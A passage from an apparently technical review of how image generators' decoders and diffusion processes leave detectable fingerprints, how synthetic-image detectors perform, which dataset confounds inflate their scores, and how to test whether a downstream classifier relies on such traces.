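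Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, put this argument in terms of variance. For an image x with latent z, the decoder with the smallest squared error returns the average of all images that share z, written E[x | z]. The total variance splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The reconstructions contain only what the latent records. They lose the rest of the image, including sensor noise, which makes up much of the power at the highest frequencies. The proof assumes that squared error dominates training and that the latent is nearly independent of the noise. Real decoders also train against a discriminator and a loss based on visual similarity, which reward them for generating plausible texture, so the amount of high-frequency power they lose has to be measured.

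Lin and colleagues measured the effect of a round trip through the autoencoder of PixArt-α, a text-to-image model. It raised the spectral exponent of real photographs from about 2.19 to 2.48 and removed roughly 37% of their power above half the Nyquist frequency. They also found that the decoder makes this hard to correct by adjusting the denoiser. Small changes to the latent altered the picture's high frequencies 3.5 to 11 times less than equal changes made directly to pixels. Adversarial training that had nearly corrected DeCo's spectrum left the high-frequency share of power almost unchanged in PixArt-α and in SANA, another latent model. The fine detail in these models therefore depends largely on the decoder.

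The decoder's upsampling also adds a periodic pattern across the whole image. This can happen even when the decoder loses detail, because it can reduce the total power in the upper half of the spectrum and still leave isolated peaks there, or the upturn at the highest frequencies that Ricker and colleagues saw in Latent Diffusion.

The positions of such patterns vary between generators. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, found vertical stripes in the average spectrum of ProGAN, a GAN, and isolated spots in that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They argue that different generators' fingerprints occupy largely separate frequencies and combine by addition. For eight pairs of generators, they added the two generators' deviations from real images and compared the sum with the difference between the generators, finding an average correlation of 0.874. But the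 sum and the difference would also agree if one fingerprint were much stronger than the other, so the test is only suggestive.

### How editing one region changes the rest

Nebioglu and colleagues isolated the decoder's effect by passing real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any diffusion. The reconstruction errors closely resembled the changes the full model makes when editing a photograph. Across images, reconstruction loss correlated with high-frequency content at 0.941, so images with more fine detail tended to lose more.

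Inpainting replaces a marked region of a photograph and is meant to leave the rest alone. A latent diffusion model first encodes the whole photograph. At each denoising step, it generates new latent values inside the marked region and fills in the rest from the original photograph's latent. The decoder then redraws the entire picture from the combined latent, so pixels far from the edit change even if their latent values are identical to the original's. In one example, the marked region covered only a person's nose, but the area around an eye came out distorted.

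The round trip alone produced 97.3% of the shift in the spectrum of the unedited background, and running the denoiser added 1.6%. These figures describe regions where the denoiser had nothing new to generate, so they do not show that the decoder is responsible for 97% of the fingerprint in an image generated from scratch.

A synthetic-image detector responded in the same way. It classified 1% of untouched photographs as generated, and 91% after a round trip. For inpainted pictures the figure was 89%, and it was still 88% when the researchers restored the original content in the edited region but kept the decoded background. The detector was therefore responding almost entirely to the decoded background, even though the median edit in their collection covered only about 4% of the picture. In a training set with inserted objects, the fingerprint can therefore cover the entire frame.

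The strength of the fingerprint depends on the scene. The background shift was larger in cluttered indoor photographs than in portraits, even though the edits there covered less of the frame. Images from two classes may therefore carry traces of different strength after passing through the same decoder, because one class has more fine texture.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Order within Chaos* that the denoiser and the decoder both make neighbouring pixels more alike than they are in camera images, where sensor noise sets a minimum level of variation. Their proof assumes, rather than shows, that generated regions vary less than this minimum. Local smoothness is at best a statistical sign of generation because, as they note, real photographs also contain areas with equally little variation, such as plain backgrounds.

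### Final components that generators share

If the last network leaves much of the fingerprint, generators with similar last networks should leave similar traces. *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 generators by the component that produces the pixels. Many end in a latent decoder, and others end in a denoiser or a network that turns a sequence of codes from a fixed list into an image. A few, including GANs, turn random numbers into pixels in a single stage.

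They then passed real photographs through one final component of each of the first three kinds. For the latent decoder (Stable Diffusion 2.1) and the code-based decoder (JanusPro), they encoded each photograph and decoded it again. For the denoiser (PixelFlow), they added noise to each photograph and removed it. They trained synthetic-image detectors to distinguish the results from the original photographs, so the training data contained no fully generated images. One detector, trained on 100 processed images from each component and 300 real ones, averaged 98.83% accuracy over 22 test sets.

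Several of those test sets are less new than the others because they come from the Stable Diffusion family, whose decoder supplied a third of the processed images. Still, the detectors also worked across categories. One trained only on round trips through Stable Diffusion's decoder scored 99.7% both on images from DALL·E 3, which ends in a denoiser, and on images from LlamaGen, which ends in a code-based decoder. It also scored between 96% and 99% on satellite images from a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for them. Retraining a generator for a special subject apparently does not always remove its traces.

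The results are strong evidence that different generators share some trace, but weaker evidence that one type of component adds it as a pattern. If one did, a detector should do best on generators that end in the component it was trained on. But a detector trained on HiDream's own latent decoder reached 90.5% accuracy on HiDream, while one trained on Stable Diffusion's decoder reached 99.15%. A detector could also succeed across categories by learning what camera images contain and every reconstruction loses, such as sensor noise. The absence of camera traces is not strictly a fingerprint, though a downstream model could respond to either.

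### Traces at low and medium frequencies

Most of the traces described so far lie at high frequencies. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, looked for others by regenerating the same photograph from increasing levels of noise. They used DDIM, a sampler that adds no random noise, so its steps can be approximately reversed. They ran it backwards from the latent of a real photograph to a chosen noise level k, then forwards to a finished image. When k is small, the model redoes only the last few steps and the copy is almost identical to the original. At the maximum level, T, the model regenerates the image from nearly pure noise and the content can change.

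They did this for 1,000 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Two measures of similarity to the original stayed nearly constant up to about half of T. Long before that point, a synthetic-image detector began to classify the copies as generated. It used features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, and had been trained on other images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The depicted scene had hardly changed, so the detector must have responded to subtler differences.

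To locate the traces the detector uses, Cozzolino and colleagues swapped frequencies between photographs and their copies regenerated from 0.4T. The detector tended to classify an image as generated when its low frequencies came from the copy and its high frequencies from the photograph, and as real when the combination was reversed. Swapping even a narrow band of the lowest frequencies could change the decision. They ran this test only on photographs whose copies the detector had already recognised, so it shows which frequencies the detector relies on when it succeeds, but does not rule out high-frequency traces that it ignores.

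The autoencoder alone had little effect on this detector. It classified 97.9% of real photographs as real, and 95.5% after they were encoded and decoded by Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder. The detector in the inpainting study had classified 91% of such images as generated. That detector thus responds to traces left mainly by the decoder, and this one to traces left mainly by the diffusion process.

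As k rose, the variance of the regenerated latents fell, and so did their effective dimensionality, which measures how evenly variation is spread over different directions. It equals exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of the total variance along each principal direction. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The regenerated latents therefore varied in fewer ways than the real ones. Effective dimensionality was lowest when k was around three quarters of T and then partly recovered, probably because the content had begun to change.

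Cozzolino and colleagues do not settle what causes the low-frequency traces. One possible explanation is the size of the latent grid. If the decoder enlarges each side of the grid eightfold, the finest pattern the latent can hold repeats every two latent positions, or every 16 pixels, which is a low frequency in the finished image. An error that is high-frequency for the denoiser could therefore appear as a low-frequency error in the image. *SPAE* (2026) reports that, for ordinary autoencoders, the spectrum of generated latents closely matches that of encoded ones, with small deviations at these high latent frequencies.

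The decoder may also move information between frequencies. *Spectrum Matching* (2026) cites evidence that the high-frequency part of Stable Diffusion's latent carries much of the image's low-frequency content. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) studied a different autoencoder with a much deeper latent. It found that images decoded from the low latent frequencies alone kept only basic colours and layout, while the high latent frequencies carried most of the detail and recognisable content. No one has tested whether errors at high latent frequencies cause the traces that Cozzolino and colleagues measured.

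Low-frequency traces can survive processing that removes fine detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel multiplies the amplitude at frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²f²). This leaves less than 1% of the amplitude at the Nyquist frequency (one cycle every two pixels), but 95% for a wave that repeats every 20 pixels. The lowest-frequency peak from a decoder that upsamples eightfold, at one cycle every eight pixels, keeps 73%. Shrinking an image to half its width removes waves shorter than four pixels and halves the period of the rest, so the eight-pixel pattern remains but repeats every four pixels.

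The measurements agree with this arithmetic. The DINOv3-based detector shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels before analysis, and its accuracy changed little under further resizing or JPEG compression. The decoder's grid is more fragile. In the 2023 tests by Corvi and colleagues, strong compression hid it completely behind the pattern of JPEG blocks. Developers routinely shrink and compress training images, which may weaken one trace of the generator but leave another for a downstream model to learn.

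## How easily fingerprints are classified, and why that does not prove they are used

A synthetic-image detector is trained to label images as real or generated, so it has to use whatever separates the two. A downstream model is trained on different labels and may ignore the fingerprint, so high detection accuracy does not show that the downstream model uses it.

### Detecting images from unfamiliar generators

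In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from the GAN ProGAN, and tested it on ten other generators. They measured its average precision, which reflects how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The detector scored 96.3 on StyleGAN but only 67.0 on GauGAN, which turns sketched layouts into scenes. Randomly blurring and JPEG-compressing the training images raised the GauGAN score to 98.1. It also lowered the score on SAN, a network that enlarges photographs, from 93.6 to 63.9, probably because SAN's trace lies in fine detail that blurring removes.

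A detector can rank images well and still classify them badly. When Gragnaniello and colleagues retested this detector with a fixed threshold, its accuracy was 71.5% on StyleGAN2 and 59.2% on BigGAN, where guessing gives 50%. They then removed the step that shrinks the image in the network's first layer, and accuracy rose to 92.2% and 93.5%.

More recent detectors start from large pretrained vision models. Cozzolino and colleagues left the DINOv3 model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using real photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. They report an average AUC of 98.6% for the largest version of DINOv3 over nine generators absent from training, including one without a latent decoder. AUC is the probability that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*,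 Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) lightly fine-tuned a smaller DINOv3 model and reached a mean of 97.4% over 14 unseen generators.

Detectors do much worse on images that circulate online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images, most of which had circulated as evidence for some claim, and 638 genuine photographs. Ten detectors scored between 50.5% and 66.6% in balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on real and on generated images. One detector that averaged 95.0% on eight other benchmarks scored 60.6% on this one. The collection includes screenshots, recompressed files and small edits to genuine photographs, so the low scores have several causes.

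These failures are weak evidence about downstream models. A network trained on generated images sees thousands of examples from the same generator, usually processed in the same way, so the relevant measurement is how well a classifier can recognise a generator it was trained on.

### Differences that people cannot see

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurately classifiers separate real images from those made by several diffusion models. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained from random weights on 100,000 ImageNet photographs and 100,000 images from U-ViT-H/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It classified 99.95% of new images correctly. Nineteen graduate students with machine learning experience did much worse at picking the real image from a pair, although they could zoom in on large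 high-resolution screens. As a check, the team also trained classifiers to separate two sets of images from the same generator. These scored between 50% and 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

They then cropped the images and trained a new classifier for each crop size. Accuracy was 99.97% on the central 32 × 32 pixels and 99.78% on the central 16 × 16, a patch too small to show most objects. Crops from random positions worked equally well, so the difference between real and generated images must be present across the whole picture.

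Another set of classifiers received only some of the frequencies in each image. They did well on the bands from 10 to 30, 30 to 50 and 50 to 100 cycles across the image, and on the frequencies above 100 alone (the Nyquist frequency here is 128). They struggled only with the band below 10 cycles, which holds broad shading and layout. You et al. conclude that U-ViT-H/2 reproduces low frequencies better than high ones.

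A trace can be easy to learn in one frequency band while a particular network relies on another. This may explain why the result from You and colleagues seems to conflict with the finding by Cozzolino and colleagues that their detectors depend mainly on low frequencies. You and colleagues measured what a new classifier can learn from one band alone, while Cozzolino and colleagues measured which band an existing detector uses when it has the whole image. The two studies also used different generators and networks.

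Classifiers could also tell generators apart. U-ViT-H/2 and another diffusion model, DiT-XL/2, have almost the same FID (Fréchet inception distance), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones in the features of a pretrained network. A ResNet-50 still separated their images with 99.66% accuracy. The smallest and largest versions of EDM2, a third diffusion model, differ more in FID, but classifiers separated their images with only 57% to 75% accuracy. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend more on a generator's design and training than on the quality of its images.

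### Differences in format, size and subject

A high detection score may come partly from how the dataset was assembled. ImageNet photographs, for example, were JPEG files before You et al. processed them, so compression may account for some of the difference between them and generated images. Their comparison of U-ViT-H/2 with DiT-XL/2 is less open to this objection because neither set contains photographs.

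*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an extreme case in a collection of real and StyleGAN-generated faces. Every JPEG file contains a table of the rounding steps used to compress it. All the real images shared one table and all the generated images shared another, so a program could separate the classes without reading any pixels. One detector reached an AUC of 99.6% on this collection, but there is no way to tell from the paper how much of that came from StyleGAN's fingerprint.

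Compression can also distort tests of robustness. In GenImage, a widely used benchmark, the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression appeared to improve one detector on this benchmark. First re-encoding all the images at the same quality halved the improvement, and images from one generator accounted for nearly all the rest.

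Converting images to a common file format may not remove every trace of their original formats. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset whose real images came as WebP files and whose generated images came as JPEGs. Converting the generated images to WebP made the file types match but left traces of JPEG's 8 × 8 grid. Saving everything as JPEG could then have created a new shortcut, because only the generated images would have been JPEG-compressed twice on the same grid.

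Image size can have a similar effect. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) tested three classifiers trained to tell which web collection a photograph came from. Given 1,000 computer-made textures, each 100 × 100 pixels and without recognisable content, all three classifiers assigned most of them to DataComp, where that size is common.

Differences in image size can also leave traces after resizing. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a detector that Corvi and colleagues published in 2022. Its generated training images all measured 256 × 256 pixels, while many of the real ones were larger. During training, the software cut random pieces from each image and resized them to 256 × 256, so it only enlarged pieces of generated images but shrank many pieces of real ones. The detector came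 to associate enlarging with generated images and shrinking with real ones. Shrinking images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 sharply lowered the detector's estimate that they were generated, and enlarging real photographs raised it.

Subject matter can shift the scores too. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Semantic Artifacts for Generalized AI-generated Image Detection*, trained a detector on real and generated bedrooms and tested it on churches. At the usual threshold of 50%, it labelled none of the generated churches as generated, although its average precision was 99.9. It still gave generated churches higher scores than real ones, but all the scores were far below 50%, and the best threshold among those they tried was 0.001%. The detector could therefore still pick up the fingerprint in churches, despite its poor accuracy at the usual threshold.

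### Matched pairs of real and reconstructed images

Sundara Rajan and colleagues removed most of these differences by pairing every real photograph with a reconstruction made by passing it through an encoder and then a latent decoder. These reconstructions formed the generated class, so both classes had the same subjects, sizes and proportions. In one version, each training batch also contained both members of a pair, cropped and resized identically.

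They applied the method to 179,257 photographs using the autoencoder of Latent Diffusion. The resulting detector's scores changed much less when they resized test images, and it did better on images that had been randomly compressed, resized, blurred and recoloured. On images altered this way from Playground, a latent diffusion model with a much larger denoiser, the detector by Corvi and colleagues recognised 24% and the best paired version recognised 76%. Both correctly classified more than 98% of similarly altered real photographs.

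The photographs mattered little for recognising generated images. Sundara Rajan and colleagues replaced them with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, and paired each pattern with a copy encoded and decoded by the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A detector trained on these pairs recognised at least 98% of unprocessed images from each of six groups of latent diffusion models, but it also misclassified 15% of real photographs. The network had learned from ImageNet photographs during pretraining, but it could not have learned from the pairs to link a photograph's subject with being real or generated. This is strong evidence that the decoder's fingerprint alone is enough for detection.

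Matched pairs do not remove every confound. Some of the real photographs contained traces of WebP compression that the round trip did not reproduce, and the detector learned to treat them as a sign of a real image. The method also ties the detector to one kind of decoder. On images from FLUX.1-dev, whose latent has 16 channels instead of the usual four, the best version recognised only 26%. The DINOv3 detector by Cozzolino and colleagues, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, had an AUC of 99.6% on Flux images, which again suggests that the two detectors respond to different traces.

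### Fingerprints in the features of pretrained models

Many downstream models consist of a large, frozen pretrained network and a small classifier trained on its features. The results with DINOv3 show that a frozen network can keep the fingerprint even though it was never trained to detect generated images.

You et al. found the same with two older networks, MAE and MoCo v3, both pretrained on ImageNet without labels. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, and MoCo v3 by matching differently altered copies of the same image. Linear classifiers separated ImageNet photographs from U-ViT-H/2 images with 91.7% accuracy using MAE features and 77.4% using MoCo v3 features. In a harder test, the classifiers had to distinguish photographs and the outputs of three text-to-image models. Both exceeded 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%.

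A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a network for describing images in detail, including statistics that differ between real and generated images. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute the success of these features to differences at low and medium frequencies, which also carry the shapes and textures needed for recognition. A network cannot easily discard those frequencies without losing useful information. Within the DINOv3 family, larger networks generally separated real from generated images better. The average AUC rose from 88.2% for the smallest convolutional version to 98.8% for the largest transformer.

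A fingerprint can be detectable in an image's features even if a classifier trained on those features does not use it. Let h(x) be the frozen features of an image, and let δ be the average shift that the fingerprint causes in them. A linear synthetic-image detector computes u · h(x) + c, with weights u trained so that u · δ is large. A downstream classifier on the same features computes a score w · h(x) + b for each class, and the fingerprint changes that score by w · δ on average. With two features and δ = (0, 1), the fingerprint does not change the score if w = (1, 0), but raises it by 0.5 if w = (1, 0.5).

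The detector's accuracy therefore shows that a suitable u exists but does not determine w. If the fingerprint predicts the task label, training may favor weights that respond to it, and freezing the pretrained network does not prevent this.

### Two conflicting measurements of EDM

Published detection scores for the same generator can differ widely. EDM is a pixel-space diffusion model often used to imitate CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. In *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023) trained a classifier to separate 50,000 real images from 50,000 EDM images. Its accuracy was 56.15% from pixels and 58.91% from a frequency representation. They concluded that EDM's images are almost the same as real ones when used as input to a classifier. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real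 Data Augmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a corresponding accuracy above 98%.

You et al. explained much of the gap by training each classifier twice on the same EDM and CIFAR-10 data, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Study | Classifier | Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and Fukuda | ResNet-18 | Not stated | 56.15% |
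| You and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Random | 56.13% |
| You and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.25% |
| You and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T | Random | 53.27% |
| You and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 98.43% |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | ResNet-110 | Not stated | Over 98% |

Pretraining alone changed the result by 40 percentage points or more. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's score is what one would expect from a network trained from random weights, though they do not report the starting weights. You et al. chose a short training schedule because pretrained networks learn quickly, so the randomly initialised networks might have improved with more training.

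The accuracy of over 98% probably has other causes as well. The ResNet-110 that Wang and colleagues used is designed for images as small as those in CIFAR-10. Their EDM images were also further from the real ones, with an FID of 8.33, compared with 1.79 for those that You and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues also do not state whether they measured the accuracy on images held out of training.

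The two kinds of score do not carry equal weight as evidence. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible classifier has accuracy

½ + ½T

where T is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A classifier's accuracy on a large set of new images therefore gives a lower limit for T. An accuracy of 98% means that T is at least 0.96. An accuracy of 56.15% means only that T is at least about 0.12, and it sets no upper limit. The classifier may have missed a large difference, as the randomly initialised networks did.

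A low score still indicates how easily a given network can learn the fingerprint. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's classifier reached 89.56% on images from StyleGAN3, so it could learn some fingerprints, but it did much worse on EDM's. A downstream model with a similar design and training may also be slow to learn EDM's fingerprint, but the low score doesn't show that a pretrained model would be.

### Separable images that still improve a classifier

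In the study that reported over 98% separability, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the generated images were useful for training. They used a method they call closed-set augmentation, which trains a generator only on the images available for the classification task, so that it brings in no outside data, and adds its output to the training set. The generator was EDM for CIFAR-10 and for BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of eight types of blood cell. For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they used the latent diffusion model DiT and retrained its autoencoder as well.

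Generated images improved accuracy on real test images in all three datasets. On the full BloodMNIST training set, adding four generated images for every real one raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%, which removed about a third of the errors. On CIFAR-10, without any other augmentation, adding one generated image per real one raised accuracy from 85.00% to 90.53%, while random cropping alone raised it to 89.90%. You et al. also found that adding EDM images to CIFAR-10 generally improved accuracy.

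To compare the value of real and generated images, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. For CIFAR-10 it is

s ≈ 0.88^(n/5,000) × (2.53^r − 1)

where n is the number of real images at the start, r is the number of extra real images as a multiple of n, and s is the number of generated images, also as a multiple of n, that would give the same accuracy. Starting with 5,000 real images, another 5,000 are worth about 6,700 generated ones, and another 10,000 are worth about 24,000. The returns from generated images therefore diminish quickly. The formula is only a rough guide. With 25,000 images at the start, it values another 25,000 real images at about 20,000 generated ones, which contradicts the paper's own statement that matching real data always takes more generated images.

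Wang and colleagues also plotted the features that two classifiers extracted from real and generated images. In the features of an ordinary classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images, the two sets overlapped considerably. In the features of a classifier trained to separate them, they formed clearly distinct groups. A network trained to recognise objects can therefore represent real and generated images similarly even when they are easy to classify by source.

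The overlap suggests that a classifier trained on the mixture ignores the fingerprint, but does not prove it. The ordinary classifier was trained only on real images, so it could not have learned to associate the fingerprint with a class. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a difference that a linear classifier would find in the full set of features.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because it comes from classifiers trained on the mixture and tested on real images. Every class included generated images, so the fingerprint predicted the label poorly. If the classifiers relied on it at all, the benefit of the extra images outweighed the harm.

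However, some BloodMNIST classes have many more images than others, and Wang and colleagues added the same number of generated images to each. This made the classes more balanced, which may account for part of the improvement. It also left rare classes with a larger share of generated images. The full training set has about 12,000 images, so adding four times as many generated images in total gives each of the eight classes about 6,000. A class with 800 real images would then be 88% generated, and one with 2,400 would be 71% generated. The fingerprint would therefore weakly predict that an image belongs to a rare class, and we cannot tell from the published accuracies whether the classifier used that information.

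### Measuring reliance with a paired test

The round trip that produced matched pairs for training detectors can also measure a downstream model's reliance on the decoder's fingerprint. Take n real images xᵢ that the model has not seen, and let f(x) be the model's output, such as its score for one class. The mean change in output is

R(f) = (1/n) Σ [f(D(E(xᵢ))) − f(xᵢ)]

The content stays almost the same within each pair, so a model that responds only to content should give an R close to zero. If one class had more generated images in training, f should be the score for that class, and a positive R would mean that the round trip raises that score on average. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so it is sensible to report the mean absolute change as well.

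*BIAS-ID* (2026) applies the same principle to synthetic-image detectors, measuring how their scores shift when an image is compressed or rotated. R can vary greatly between networks that all detect generated images well. As the previous section described, a round trip through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder made the detector in the inpainting study classify most photographs as generated, but it had little effect on the DINOv3 detector.

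The test has a serious confound, because the round trip also removes sensor noise, fine texture and some traces of compression. A model that needs fine texture to recognise an object may change its output for that reason alone. The remedy is to run the same test on a control model f₀ of the same design, trained for the same task on real images only. The control has never seen the fingerprint paired with a label, so its response estimates the effect of the lost detail and of any general sensitivity to unfamiliar patterns. The quantity of interest is then

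R(f) − R(f₀)

If the round trip raises a model's average probability for one class by 0.30 and the control's by 0.05, the estimated effect of training on generated images is the difference, 0.25. The two models should have similar accuracy and comparable output scales, because a more confident model can show larger changes even if it is equally sensitive.

Even this difference does not isolate reliance on the fingerprint. A model trained on a mixture of real and generated images may have learned to associate sensor noise with one class, and the round trip removes that noise. The control does not correct for this, because nothing in its training favored that association. Such a model uses provenance, but through sensor noise rather than the generator's fingerprint. Blurring the real images to remove about as much detail as the round trip does, without adding the decoder's pattern, would help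 separate the two effects.

Researchers can also remove part of the fingerprint from generated images. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) tests synthetic-image detectors this way. It removes the peaks from each image's spectrum and counts how many images a detector still classifies as generated. Removing the peaks changes less of the image than a round trip does, but it tests only whether the detector relies on the peaks.

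A model could also get a result near zero on the round-trip test and still rely on the low-frequency traces that the denoiser leaves, because the round trip adds only the decoder's fingerprint. To test for the denoiser's traces, one can partly noise a real image and let the diffusion model restore it, as Cozzolino and colleagues did, while checking that the content has not changed.

### Why heat maps are weak evidence

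Researchers often use heat maps to check what a classifier has learned. Grad-CAM, a common method, weights the features in a late layer of the network by how strongly they affect the score for a class. This produces a coarse map of the image regions that contributed most to the score.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda compared Grad-CAM maps for classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 images with maps for classifiers trained on increasingly synthetic versions. The maps stayed much the same while accuracy on real images fell from 89.52% to 84.15%. Yamaguchi and Fukuda took the similarity of the maps as a sign that generated images have no noticeable negative effect on what the classifier learns. The maps cannot support that conclusion, because they also did not show whatever caused the fall in accuracy.

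A heat map shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not which frequencies are present, and those are what define a fingerprint. If a classifier responds to a periodic pattern on a dog's fur, the map highlights the dog, just as it would if the classifier had recognised the fur. If the fingerprint covers the whole frame, there is no particular region for the map to highlight.

The maps can also miss information that a network has. Zheng and colleagues found almost no active regions when they mapped their bedroom detector's response to generated churches, yet the detector ranked generated churches above real ones almost perfectly. A heat map can reveal a shortcut with a fixed location, such as the metal token in a hospital's X-rays. For a trace spread over the whole image, a change in output between paired images is much stronger evidence than a heat map.

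## When real and generated images are divided unevenly between classes

If one class in a training set is mostly generated and another is mostly real, whether an image is real or generated predicts its label. A classifier can then reduce its training error by learning the generator's fingerprint, the image content, or both.

### Why training can favour a faint cue

A fingerprint is faint at any one point but repeats across the image. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, and most then average the results, which makes a repeated cue much easier to detect. Suppose a filter's response is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation in generated images. A classifier that used one position would be right 52% of the time, while one that averaged 1,024 positions with independent noise would be right 95% of the time. In practice, neighbouring positions are not independent,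 so the gain is smaller.

Natural texture also repeats, and researchers have long disputed how much networks rely on it. Robert Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified these images by texture, whereas people usually classified them by shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether convolutional networks inherently prefer texture by training them to classify such images by either shape or texture. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture.

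Much of the preference for texture came from how developers prepare training images. A ResNet-50 trained on central crops chose the shape in 28.4% of the cases where it picked either the correct shape or the correct texture. With random crops the share was 19.5%, probably because a random crop can cut off an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Colour changes, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training together raised the share of shape choices to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Cropping also leaves a generator's fingerprint intact, but blur and noise can hide its high-frequency part.

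Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflicting images have texture everywhere, including the background, which gives texture an advantage over shape. They instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as parts of an outline. This is good evidence against a general preference for texture, but weaker evidence about fingerprints, because the filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place. A fingerprint also covers the background, so the older experiment may be a closer match for fingerprints than for natural texture.

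Networks can learn high frequencies early in training if these separate the classes well. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four classes of artificial images, one of which contained only one band of frequencies. A ResNet-18 learned that class first, even when the band was the highest of the four. They then trained the same kind of network on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and filtered the images to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for recognising zebras. The network still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% in unaltered photographs, and classified 12% of the other images as zebras. Standard data augmentation did not reliably prevent this. One method reduced the share of zebras recognised from 80% to 16% but raised the corresponding share for container ships from 54% to 88%.

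The paper calls such cues frequency shortcuts, but zebras do have stripes, so the cue fails only where stripes are missing or misleading. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) found similar cues in convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet. Classes with these cues generally had higher accuracy than others on ordinary and corrupted photographs, where texture largely survives, but lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. A generator's fingerprint is missing from every camera image, so relying on it does not help a model in deployment, even on ordinary photographs.

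In their theoretical account of availability and predictivity, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues give each feature a strength a and a separation μ, which measures how far apart the two classes lie. A feature with μ = 1 gives the right label 84% of the time, and one with μ = 3 gives it 99.9% of the time. For a wide network with one nonlinear layer, and under several approximations, the output is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

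a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

The feature that is right 99.9% of the time therefore has more influence than the other if it is more than a third as strong. When one class is entirely generated and the other entirely real, the fingerprint can predict the label almost perfectly, while the content may be ambiguous in some images, so a faint fingerprint can outweigh the content. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut becomes more available to a network as the shortcut's correlation with the true label rises.

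Once the network can separate the classes by the fingerprint, little training error remains to make it learn content. With the usual two-class cross-entropy loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the network is guessing. If the fingerprint alone raises p to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, and the network learns content about 50 times more slowly than it did at the start.

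### The security-label experiment

The company Authentic Vision makes hologram labels that customers scan with a smartphone to check whether a product is genuine. Peeling off a label exposes a diagonal grid called the VOID pattern, which a neural network has to recognise in the scan. A new label shape requires new training images, so Wimmer and colleagues tested whether generated scans could replace real ones.

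Each generator turned a picture of a label taken in the factory into a simulated smartphone scan. One was BicycleGAN, a GAN that uses an eight-number code to vary the scan's appearance. The other was Palette, a diffusion model trained on the central 128 × 128 pixels. The researchers trained separate copies of each generator for genuine and VOID labels, using about 240,000 and 20,000 real scans respectively, and generated 50,000 images per class.

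The classifier was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet. Wimmer and colleagues fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps, showed it both classes equally often and repeated each experiment five times. They tested it on 26,990 genuine and 2,448 VOID scans. All were real scans of labels that were not in the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

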